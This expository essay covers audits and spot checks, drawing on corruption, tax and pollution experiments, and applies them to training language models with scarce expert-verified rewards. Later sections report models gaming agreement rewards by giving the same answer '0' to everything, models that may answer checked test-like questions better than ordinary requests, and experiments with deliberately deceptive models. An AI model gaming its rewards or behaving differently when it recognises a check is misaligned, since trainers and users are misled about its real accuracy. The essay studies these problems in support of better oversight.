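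In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain, a difference of 8.5 percentage points (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points (p = 0.034). The result for the road alone is somewhat fragile, shrinking to 4.8 points (p = 0.12) when audited villages are compared only with unaudited ones from the same district that had spent as long in the programme. Olken attributes this to losing about a quarter of the comparison groups, which contained only audited or only unaudited villages. With the smaller works included, the same comparison still gives a difference of 9.0 points (p = 0.008).

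The threat of an audit, rather than the audit itself, seems to have reduced theft. The engineers measured every road before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction stole about as much as those still waiting for their first audit.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when everyone knew the auditors were coming. One explanation is that the chance of punishment could be small even when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of their findings concerned procedure, such as incomplete receipts or bids that suppliers had made only orally. These findings were somewhat informative, since a village whose bookkeeping scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 points less missing. But a missing receipt doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

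Olken found a larger effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. His estimates imply that missing spending in those audited villages fell to about 6%. He concluded that audits and punishments may reinforce each other, although he did not assign the election dates at random.

Some of the corruption also moved to hiring. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had such work. Perhaps the team hired relatives because they worked harder under scrutiny. Olken thought favouritism was more likely, since people with many other social ties in the village did not gain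 in the same way. Similarly, a teacher who checks grades but not written comments might get careful grades and hurried comments.

Each audit cost $335, plus about $31 worth of villagers' time at meetings, and reduced theft by about $468. After also accounting for the longer life of a better road and the cost of raising taxes, Olken estimated a net benefit of about $245 per village. The experiment compared only two audit rates, 4% and 100%, so it can't identify the best rate. If villages differ in how tempted they are to steal, they also differ in the audit rate needed to deter them, and a rate of 25% or 50% could deter many of them at much lower cost. Olken raised this possibility, citing a study of call centres in which extra monitoring brought diminishing returns.

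### Asking the neighbours to watch

In the same villages, Olken tested whether residents could do the auditors' job. The building team had to explain its spending at three public meetings before it could receive more money or close the project. Few ordinary people went, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head could invite his supporters. In a third of the villages, chosen at random, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. In another third, an anonymous comment form came with each invitation, and someone read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

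The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed comment forms per meeting, but the effect on theft was much smaller. The table shows the change in missing spending under each treatment, in percentage points, not adjusted for differences between districts or survey teams.

| Treatment | Road as a whole | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
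| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Of these figures, only the effect of audits on the road as a whole and the effect of invitations on labour come close to the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058 for both). The invitations seem to have protected wages but not materials, which made up most of the cost.

Olken's explanation is that a worker who discovers that the team has billed for his unpaid labour can demand the money for himself. But if he exposes a missing truckload of gravel, the whole village shares the benefit of a better road, so he may leave that to someone else. The invitations protected wages less where more of the workers came from outside the village and so couldn't attend, which supports this explanation.

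The villagers also had trouble detecting the theft. Their suspicions tended to be right about inflated prices but were almost unrelated to missing quantities. Nearly all the theft was in the quantities, which Olken could measure only by digging holes in the road.

The effect of the comment forms also depended on how they were distributed. Olken sent some home with schoolchildren and had neighbourhood heads, who belonged to the village government, hand out the others. Forms distributed through schools reduced missing spending by between 5 and 9 points, depending on the method of estimation. Those from neighbourhood heads had no detectable effect, and the replies were more favourable to the project even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who would praise the project.

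This is only a rough analogue of peer prediction. Olken didn't pay the villagers for their comments or compare one villager's comments with another's. The villagers were monitoring a third party whose work affected them, whereas peer graders report on items that mostly don't. The weak average effect therefore isn't evidence against rewards for agreement. If anything, a reward for useful reports might have helped with materials, where each villager had little reason to make the effort. But it would not have helped villagers see how much gravel lay under the surface, and supporters chosen by the neighbourhood heads could have earned it by agreeing that all was well.

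The averages also hide an interaction between audits and invitations. Olken assigned the two independently, so nearly half of the villages that received invitations also expected auditors. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, analyzed these villages separately and found that encouraging participation had a large effect on missing spending only where no audit was due. They suggest that people stop monitoring when they believe a competent outsider will do it. Olken had also noticed that theft in audited villages seemed to shift from wages to materials when more people attended the meetings. This may have contributed, although the pattern was mostly too weak to be statistically reliable.

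If the reanalysis is right, Olken's average understates what neighbours can achieve when nobody else is checking. The reanalysis also implies that a village expecting an audit gained little from having its residents watch too, even though the residents, unlike the students in Gao and colleagues' theorem, couldn't earn rewards by agreeing.

### Income that someone else also reports

Villagers knew little about the gravel, and some were allies of the people they were watching. An employer, by contrast, knows exactly what it paid a worker and usually has no reason to help the worker hide it. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much information from a second source, such as an employer, affects tax evasion in Denmark in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*

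Researchers drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning them how likely their next return was to be audited. The first round of audits showed who was evading, and comparisons between groups showed how people reacted to a past audit and to the threat of a future one.

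The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties report most Danish income, the overall rate of evasion was modest. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on the income that third parties reported.

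An example with invented figures shows why the letters would have this pattern. Suppose that someone who hides 100 kroner of income saves 40 in tax and, if caught, pays the 40 plus a fine of another 40. Hiding the money is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 50%. A plumber who takes cash may face a 5% chance, because the authority will find the money only if it audits him. A letter that makes an audit much more likely can change his mind. If an employee leaves out part of her salary, her return won't match her employer's report, and a computer can check every return for such mismatches. Her chance of being caught is already close to 100%, so the letter gives her no new reason to be honest.

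The question in the study's title is whether taxpayers comply because they are unwilling or unable to cheat. Honesty can't fully explain the low overall rate of evasion, because evasion was common wherever nobody else reported the income.

This supports cross-checking reports, provided that the second source is independent. An employer reports wages without knowing what the worker will declare, and if it deducts those wages from its taxable profit, understating them raises its own tax bill. Its report is, for practical purposes, a trusted answer, and it is cheap enough that the authority can check every return against it. But like students who all grade by length, a builder and his workers can give matching reports that are false, if he pays them in cash and neither side declares it.

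Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and the letters but not third-party reporting, so the gap between the two kinds of income isn't an experimental result. Income that people report themselves often comes from running a business, which may attract people who are more willing to take risks or may involve more complicated accounts. But even a thorough audit can miss cash that left no record, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one. The letters strengthen the case that third-party reporting helps explain the gap, since a difference in character alone would be unlikely to produce a response on one kind of income and none on the other.

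### Inspectors whose clients pay them

Third-party reports lose most of their value when the third party depends on whoever it is reporting on. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, to change this arrangement.

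The existing system produced very poor information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. For most of them, proper measurements would have cost more than they paid, so some auditors had presumably invented their readings. Independent technicians repeated the measurements and found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. In their summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of factories over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually were.

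The experiment covered 473 factories. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations and supported this one, 233 of them entered the new system. It had four parts:

1. The experimenters assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
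3. Technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the rate but not which readings would be repeated.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

The third part is a spot check, in which the technicians supply the trusted answers. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, a fall of about 80%. Before the reform, auditors had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system removed 50% to 70% of that bias. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

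The factories responded too, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. In practice the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate reading. This fits Stigler's argument that penalties should rise with the seriousness of an offence.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of this improvement was due to the back-checks, because every factory in the new system received all the changes at once. Randomly assigning auditors to factories could have mattered a great deal on its own, since a factory could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome result. The higher fee gave auditors something to lose if the regulator withdrew their licence. In the first year, the back-checks carried no announced penalty or reward, although auditors may have expected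 bad results to count against them. Linking pay to accuracy in the second year may have improved reporting further, but the evidence for this doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

The parts of the reform probably also depended on one another. Suppose that an auditor who reports the truth loses two more years of fees from that client. With a 20% chance of a back-check, a false report would have to cost him at least ten years of those fees for honesty to be the better choice, even if measuring took no effort. Once a central fund pays him and the factory can't replace him, that loss disappears, and the threat of a check has to outweigh only the effort of taking the readings and any bribe from the factory. A back-check rate that worked in the reformed system could therefore fail in the old one. To isolate the effect of the checks, the experimenters would have had to assign different back-check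 rates to auditors working under the same contract.

Pollution varies from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading will differ somewhat from one taken two weeks later. Judging an auditor on many readings, as Stigler proposed for offenders, helps distinguish this variation from a habit of reporting just below the limit.

### Likelihood against severity

In all three settings, people became more honest when a check became more likely or more accurate. None of the experiments randomly varied the size of the penalty, so they don't test Becker's argument that a heavier penalty can replace frequent checks. Most of the evidence on that argument comes from criminal justice.

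In *Deterrence*, a review for economists, Nagin (2013) found consistent evidence that changes in police presence deter crime, whether a city hires more officers or deploys them differently. Lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. In a later review chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin restated an old principle, arguing that the certainty of being caught deters crime, rather than the severity of the punishment.

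Such evidence is hard to collect, because crime affects punishment as well as the other way round. A state with rising crime may respond with longer sentences, which can make long sentences look ineffective. Early studies could not separate the two directions. They also couldn't tell whether prison deterred people or merely kept offenders off the streets. Nagin therefore relied on five later studies that he considered convincing:

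- A randomised trial by David Weisburd and others found that people were much more likely to pay overdue court fines when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions with similar people who had narrowly avoided a second. Arrests were about 20% lower in the first group, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
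- Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect from a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that imposed much longer sentences for gun crimes.
- David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a drop in offending in Florida at the age of 18, when adult penalties begin. They found only a very small one, which could easily have been due to chance.
- Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men thought jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely once they legally became adults, but found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

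Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns, where the first weeks in jail deter a good deal and an extra year on top of a long sentence adds little. Graders and annotators typically stand to lose a small amount of credit or pay, which puts them at the lower end of the scale, where Nagin thinks increases in severity still have an effect. His evidence is a reason to doubt schemes with tiny checking rates and ruinous penalties, but it doesn't show that a teacher would gain nothing by doubling the stake on each essay from R to 2R.

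The effect of police presence may not carry over fully to spot checks either. A burglar can see an officer, but a reporter has to anticipate a check that happens after the report is finished. The promised audits in Indonesia and the letters in Denmark are closer to spot checks, and both changed behaviour.

Nagin also suggests why being caught might matter more than the official penalty. Someone who is arrested can lose the respect of friends and family, a job or social standing, whatever the sentence. If F is this informal loss, S the official penalty and p the chance of being caught, the expected loss from an offence is p(F + S). With p at 0.10, F at 3 and S at 1, the expected loss is 0.4. Doubling the penalty raises it only to 0.5, while doubling the chance of being caught raises it to 0.8. In Becker's model, certainty deters more than severity only for people who like risk. With an informal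 loss included, it can also do so for people who care only about the average loss.

F will vary by setting. It was probably large for the Indonesian officials, who had to listen to the auditors' findings in front of their neighbours. A student whose assistant knows her by name may feel some of that embarrassment. An anonymous crowd worker has little reputation to lose beyond her platform rating, so for her the checking rate times the penalty should be a better guide.

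## Scarce expert checks in training AI systems

Taxpayers and road builders behave better when they expect an audit. In training, a program adjusts a language model after each round of rewards, so the model doesn't have to expect a check for the rewards to change its behavior. But someone still has to decide which answers deserve a reward, and for hard questions that takes an expert's time.

### Where the reward comes from

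In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers the same question many times. Each answer earns a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so a question has no effect on training if all its answers earn the same reward.

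The reward can come from several sources:

- Human raters score answers or choose the better of two. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on such judgements for its Llama 2 model. (Raters can cut corners too, for instance by asking a chatbot.)
- Another model grades the answers. This is cheap, but the grades may reflect biases that have nothing to do with quality, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes.
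- The program compares the model's answers with each other and rewards those that agree.
- An expert supplies a trusted answer, or a program tests the result, for example by running code.

Researchers call rewards from the last source verifiable rewards. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) credit these rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. They add that trusted answers are already very expensive to collect and become harder to obtain as models reach human expert level.

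Once an expert has solved a math problem, a program can check every attempt at it against the expert's answer, much as the teaching assistant could read an essay once and check everyone who graded it. But an expert has to read each long proof or piece of medical advice separately.

### Dividing a reward by its checking rate

Suppose that an expert checks each answer with probability p, and that r is the reward she would give it. If unchecked answers count as zero, the average reward is only pr. The program can correct this by dividing every checked reward by p:

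average reward = p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r.

The average update to the model is then the same as if the expert had checked everything, but individual rewards vary far more. Their second moment, which is the average of the squared reward, is

p × (r/p)² = r²/p.

At a checking rate of 5%, the program multiplies each checked reward by 20, which makes the reward's second moment 20 times as large as with full checking. In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 50 receive a multiplied reward and the rest receive zero. The resulting update is about as noisy as one based on 50 fully checked answers, so the weighting gains no information from the unchecked answers. Training on the 50 checked answers alone would work slightly better.

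The weighting matters when checking rates differ. Suppose the expert checks half of the answers to disputed questions and 5% of the others. Without weights, each answer to a disputed question would influence the model ten times as much on average as each of the others. Dividing by the checking rate gives the checked answers weights of 2 and 20, which makes the average influence equal.

A student needs a minimum checking rate because reading takes effort. A model has no such effort to avoid unless the trainer penalises long answers, so if checks are the only source of reward, any positive rate pushes the model on average towards answers that the expert approves of. A low rate mainly slows training. A teacher can compensate for a low rate with larger rewards, within the limits on penalties, but a trainer can't, because doubling every reward also doubles the noise.

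A minimum rate returns if unchecked answers earn a reward for agreement. Suppose that a model that tries to solve each problem is right 60% of the time and gives its own most common answer 70% of the time. A model that always answers "0" is right 2% of the time and always agrees with itself. Solving the problems earns at least as much if

0.60p + 0.70(1 − p) ≥ 0.02p + (1 − p), so p ≥ 0.34.

At a checking rate of 5%, always answering "0" would earn a reward of 0.95, while solving the problems would earn about 0.70. Gao and colleagues found this weakness in hybrids. But training changes a model gradually, and a stray "0" among 64 serious attempts usually matches none of the other answers, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model would ever learn to always answer "0".

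### Majority vote as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which agreement is the only reward. The program samples 64 answers to a question from the model and treats the most common one as correct. Each answer earns 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise, and the program trains the model on 32 of the answers. This is a form of output agreement in which a model's peers are copies of itself.

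Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions without showing them the solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
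| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training on one set of mathematics problems also improved scores on the others, so the models did more than adapt to particular questions. On MATH-500, the gains came close to those from training on the true answers.

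Part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest, which suggests it often failed for reasons other than difficulty. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest and 39.2% of the hardest, and its answers to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long as before. It may simply have learned to finish its answers in the expected form.

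When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If the majority answer is 17 but the true answer is 12, an attempt that gives 23 still correctly receives a reward of zero. Such cases were common because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

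The model was right only about 13% of the time, so giving every answer a zero would have been correct about 87% of the time, which is close to the 92% reward accuracy. Lucky hits also require many possible answers. If the only choices are "good" and "bad", a wrong majority reverses every reward. The limited number of choices may be one reason for the small gains on GPQA, where each question has four options.

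### When self-training collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied longer runs of this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on different problems. With two of the training sets, its best score roughly equalled that of a model trained on the true answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 problems mostly from a competition-training website, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the score from training on the true answers, then fell sharply.

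As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to produce almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a similar example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

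A model rewarded for agreement can learn to answer "0" to everything, like a class that writes "good" on every essay. Once every attempt gives the same answer, GRPO has no differences to learn from, so the agreement reward can't move the model away from that answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction would remove the reward for answering "0" to everything, but not the reward for a wrong answer that the model prefers on one question.

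He and colleagues compared several methods, including some that reward a model's confidence instead of agreement. All of them raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, and the timing depended more on the model's existing knowledge than on the method's details. In their analysis, these rewards reinforce whatever answers the model already tends to give, which makes it more reliable if it is usually right but more confident in its mistakes if it is usually wrong. Training on small sets avoided the later drop in accuracy, even when the model initially tended to give the wrong answer to every question.

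Larger votes can't correct a model that prefers a wrong answer. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the right answer wins the vote about 14% of the time with 16 samples and only about 4% with 64. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between error from taking too few samples and error in the model's underlying preference. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is unreliable, and it equalled or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it addresses only the sampling error. They note that the error in the model's preference generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

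Trainers can at least use a few trusted answers to decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model regularly on a small set of problems with known solutions and keeping the version with the best score. With 200 such problems and an accuracy of around 40%, the score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the tests can reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. Because the tests don't affect the reward, they only need to be accurate about the model's overall performance.

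Another remedy, described in *Co-rewarding* (2025), makes agreement harder to fake by comparing a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. In experiments with three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply, while that of this method's votes remained stable. Rephrasing should expose answers that depend on a question's wording, but a model that answers "0" to everything would still give matching answers.

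### Wrong votes that cancel out

Training on majority votes can apparently teach a model to answer questions that the majority got wrong. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, the trained model's individual answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this by looking at whole batches of questions.

The training program adds up the changes from every question in a batch and applies the total to the model's shared parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch of one experiment, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

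Wrong votes do lasting harm only if they push the model in a common direction. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority and B the number of questions in the batch. Let ρ measure how closely the changes suggested by two questions align, from 0 for unrelated changes to 1 for identical directions, with ρ_g for the correct changes and ρ_e for the errors. If individual errors are about as large as individual correct changes, the size of the error that pushes the model off course, relative to the correct update, is

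√( ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g] ).

Wilson and colleagues measured ρ_g at about 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. If 30% of the votes are wrong and the errors are unrelated, their effect is 21% of the correct update in a batch of 256 questions and 7% in a batch of 2,560. If the errors instead align as closely as the correct changes do, their effect is 35% in the smaller batch and 31% in the larger one, and it never falls below 30% however large the batch.

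In the models they tested, the errors from majority voting were no more closely aligned than random rewards would be. They also deliberately reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, which left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share based on length, with the longest right answers counted as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right, destroyed it. Mistakes that follow a shared cue are much more harmful than random ones, both in training a model and in grading essays.

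The explanation fits the early gains, but it doesn't guarantee they will last. In Wilson and colleagues' own runs, training on true answers still gave better final results. Their reported measurements of how errors align stop at step 20, when the model had seen about 5,100 problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline after seeing between 6,400 and 9,600 problems. It also learned from batches of only 16 problems, in which unrelated errors have less chance to cancel out.

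### Adding a few verified answers

*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much having a few true answers helps training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixtures of problems with true answers (labelled) and without them (unlabelled). The table shows the model's average score on mathematics tests.

| Training problems | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
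| 45,000 unlabelled, with majority voting | 38.2 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, with majority voting | 39.2 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, with TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, with TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 |

Training on 1,000 true answers worked slightly better than training on majority votes for 45,000 problems. Adding 3,000 majority votes to the true answers didn't help. This fits Gao and colleagues' warning about combining spot checks with rewards for agreement, but the 0.2-point difference is too small to show harm.

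TraPO uses the labelled problems to decide which votes to trust:

1. For each labelled problem, it records how the share of correct answers changes over the course of training.
2. For each unlabelled problem, it records how the share of answers that match the majority changes.
3. After a period of training on labelled problems only, it adds the unlabelled problems whose record most resembles the average labelled one.

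The model performed more than 40% better on the tenth of unlabelled problems with the closest resemblance than on the tenth with the weakest. With Llama-3.1-8B, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, whereas TraPO kept improving the model.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that TraPO beat full supervision with about a tenth of the labels. The margin was only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, and TraPO scored lower on AMC and AIME 2024, although the paper's abstract says it won on every test. The labels also had sharply diminishing returns. The first thousand produced about three-quarters of the total gain, and going from 4,000 to 45,000 added only 2.4 points, so a method with 4,000 labels needed only a small improvement to match full supervision.

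Majority votes were less useful when the labelled and unlabelled problems came from different subjects. Training on 1,000 labelled mathematics problems plus majority votes on 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields gave an average of 35.2 on the mathematics tests, compared with 39.4 from the labelled problems alone in the main experiment. TraPO reached 41.0. A trainer with true answers in one field should therefore be wary of relying on votes in another.

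Later work also uses labels to decide how far to trust the model's own signals. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, report beating full supervision with 10% of the labels by learning how right and wrong answers differ inside the model. Some of the same researchers worked on TraPO, so an independent test would be valuable. *Range-GRPO* uses a few labelled examples to estimate how uncertain a model grader's scores are, and gives each unlabelled answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a method for choosing which problems an annotator should solve when the labelling budget is limited. If such a method trains on the annotator's answers, it faces the weighting problem described above, because the chosen problems aren't a random sample.

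### Peer prediction between models

Majority voting rewards simple agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction proper to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which may be much smaller, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is

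log(probability after seeing its answer) − log(probability before).

For example, if its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 50%, it scores about 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. Like Kong and Schoenebeck, Qiu and colleagues rely on the idea that those who know more can predict the mistakes of those who know less.

In one experiment, researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair it with 120,000 pairs of answers to questions from 85 subjects. Each pair had one answer with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score, and the training used no known correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. It also worked better than having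 a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

A second experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers. Direct judgement did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction worked even when the size difference was more than a hundredfold, perhaps because checking whether one answer helps to predict another is easier for a small model than checking which is true. On 37,000 questions, peer prediction took 20 to 80 hours of processing on specialised chips, compared with 10 to 30 for direct judgement.

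The theory behind the method is more limited than these results might suggest. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives participants a higher reward than honesty if they all begin with the same beliefs. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, each participant has a single answer that it can report or distort, so the proof doesn't cover cases where the models could instead report an easier signal that they all share.

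A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, but it guarantees only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium, and only with enough participants and predictors. Suppose each question has four possible answers and the two constants that measure how much beliefs vary both equal 1. The formula then requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors to ensure with 95% probability that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one predictor, so the theorem does little to explain the experiment's success, though the bound may be far higher than necessary.

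Qiu and colleagues also say that their theorems don't cover collusion. The deceptive models in their experiments were following instructions to deceive, not trying to raise their scores. The training used a fixed set of scored answers, so the model couldn't gradually learn what raises its score, unlike the models trained by majority vote. A longer experiment that kept generating and scoring new answers would be a harder test.

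### Models that make the same mistakes

Peer models from different companies can still share errors because the companies train them on similar data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference.

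If each forecaster's errors have the same variance, averaging k forecasts multiplies it by

(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With three models and a correlation of 0.77, averaging removes only about 15% of the variance. With three people and a correlation of 0.2, it removes 53%. The comparison isn't exact, because the human figure comes from other research, and a set of surprising events would make any group of forecasters err together.

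*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong option. They did so more often when they came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were both more accurate. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than you would expect from their individual scores.

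Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found much less shared structure across 24 models, but was testing something different, namely whether failing one question predicts failing another. Beyond overall skill, the clearest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, which depended mainly on one small model. Independently drawn answers from a single model showed no detectable pattern.

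These findings are compatible, because two models can choose the same wrong answer to a chemistry question without that error predicting their answers to history questions. Shared wrong answers undermine any scheme that treats agreement between models as evidence, including a panel of model graders. Wilson and colleagues' explanation of why majority voting works requires only that errors in one subject be weakly related to answers in another. A human expert's verdict is valuable partly because she is less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as the model being checked.

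### Mistakes in the answer key

An expert's answers can be wrong too, like the teaching assistant's verdicts, and the effect on training depends on the type of question. If the key to a numerical problem is wrong, nearly every attempt earns zero, so under GRPO the problem has no effect on the model and the expert's work is wasted. If the question asks for a verdict of "good" or "bad", a wrong key rewards the wrong verdict every time. Wilson and colleagues show that when a share ε of such rewards is reversed at random, the average update shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. A 10% error rate would shrink it by a fifth. But if the expert always makes the same kind of mistake, the model will learn it.

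When models are tested against an answer key, errors in the key matter more as the models improve. Suppose that 5% of the key is wrong, that a model's mistakes are independent of these errors, and that the model and the key never give the same wrong answer. If the model is wrong on 30% of the problems, the key is wrong in about 15% of their disagreements, but if the model is wrong on only 2%, that share rises to about 72%. An expert should then recheck the key before marking the model down.

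Good checks can also mislead if a model recognises them. Crowd workers who can spot gold questions may answer only those carefully, and training can produce a similar pattern in a model without any intention to cheat. If all the checked questions look like exam problems, the rewards improve answers to exam problems, and the model may treat ordinary requests differently. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when a question looks like a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If 60% of the checks look like tests and ordinary requests never do, the model's accuracy will be 82% on the checks but 70% for users. As with gold questions, the trainer can avoid this by drawing the checks from ordinary requests after the model has answered them, though each check then needs a fresh expert answer.

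### 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, a model's output can quickly exceed what experts can review. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

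OpenAI said that an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The total is between 1,100 and 2,200 hours, depending on whether a "result" means a group or a manuscript, and many computers can share the work. Few people are qualified to review any given manuscript, and if each review took a mathematician 20 hours, reviewing them all would take more than 14,000 hours, or over seven years of full-time work.

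Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI math papers came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results appeared without full verification.

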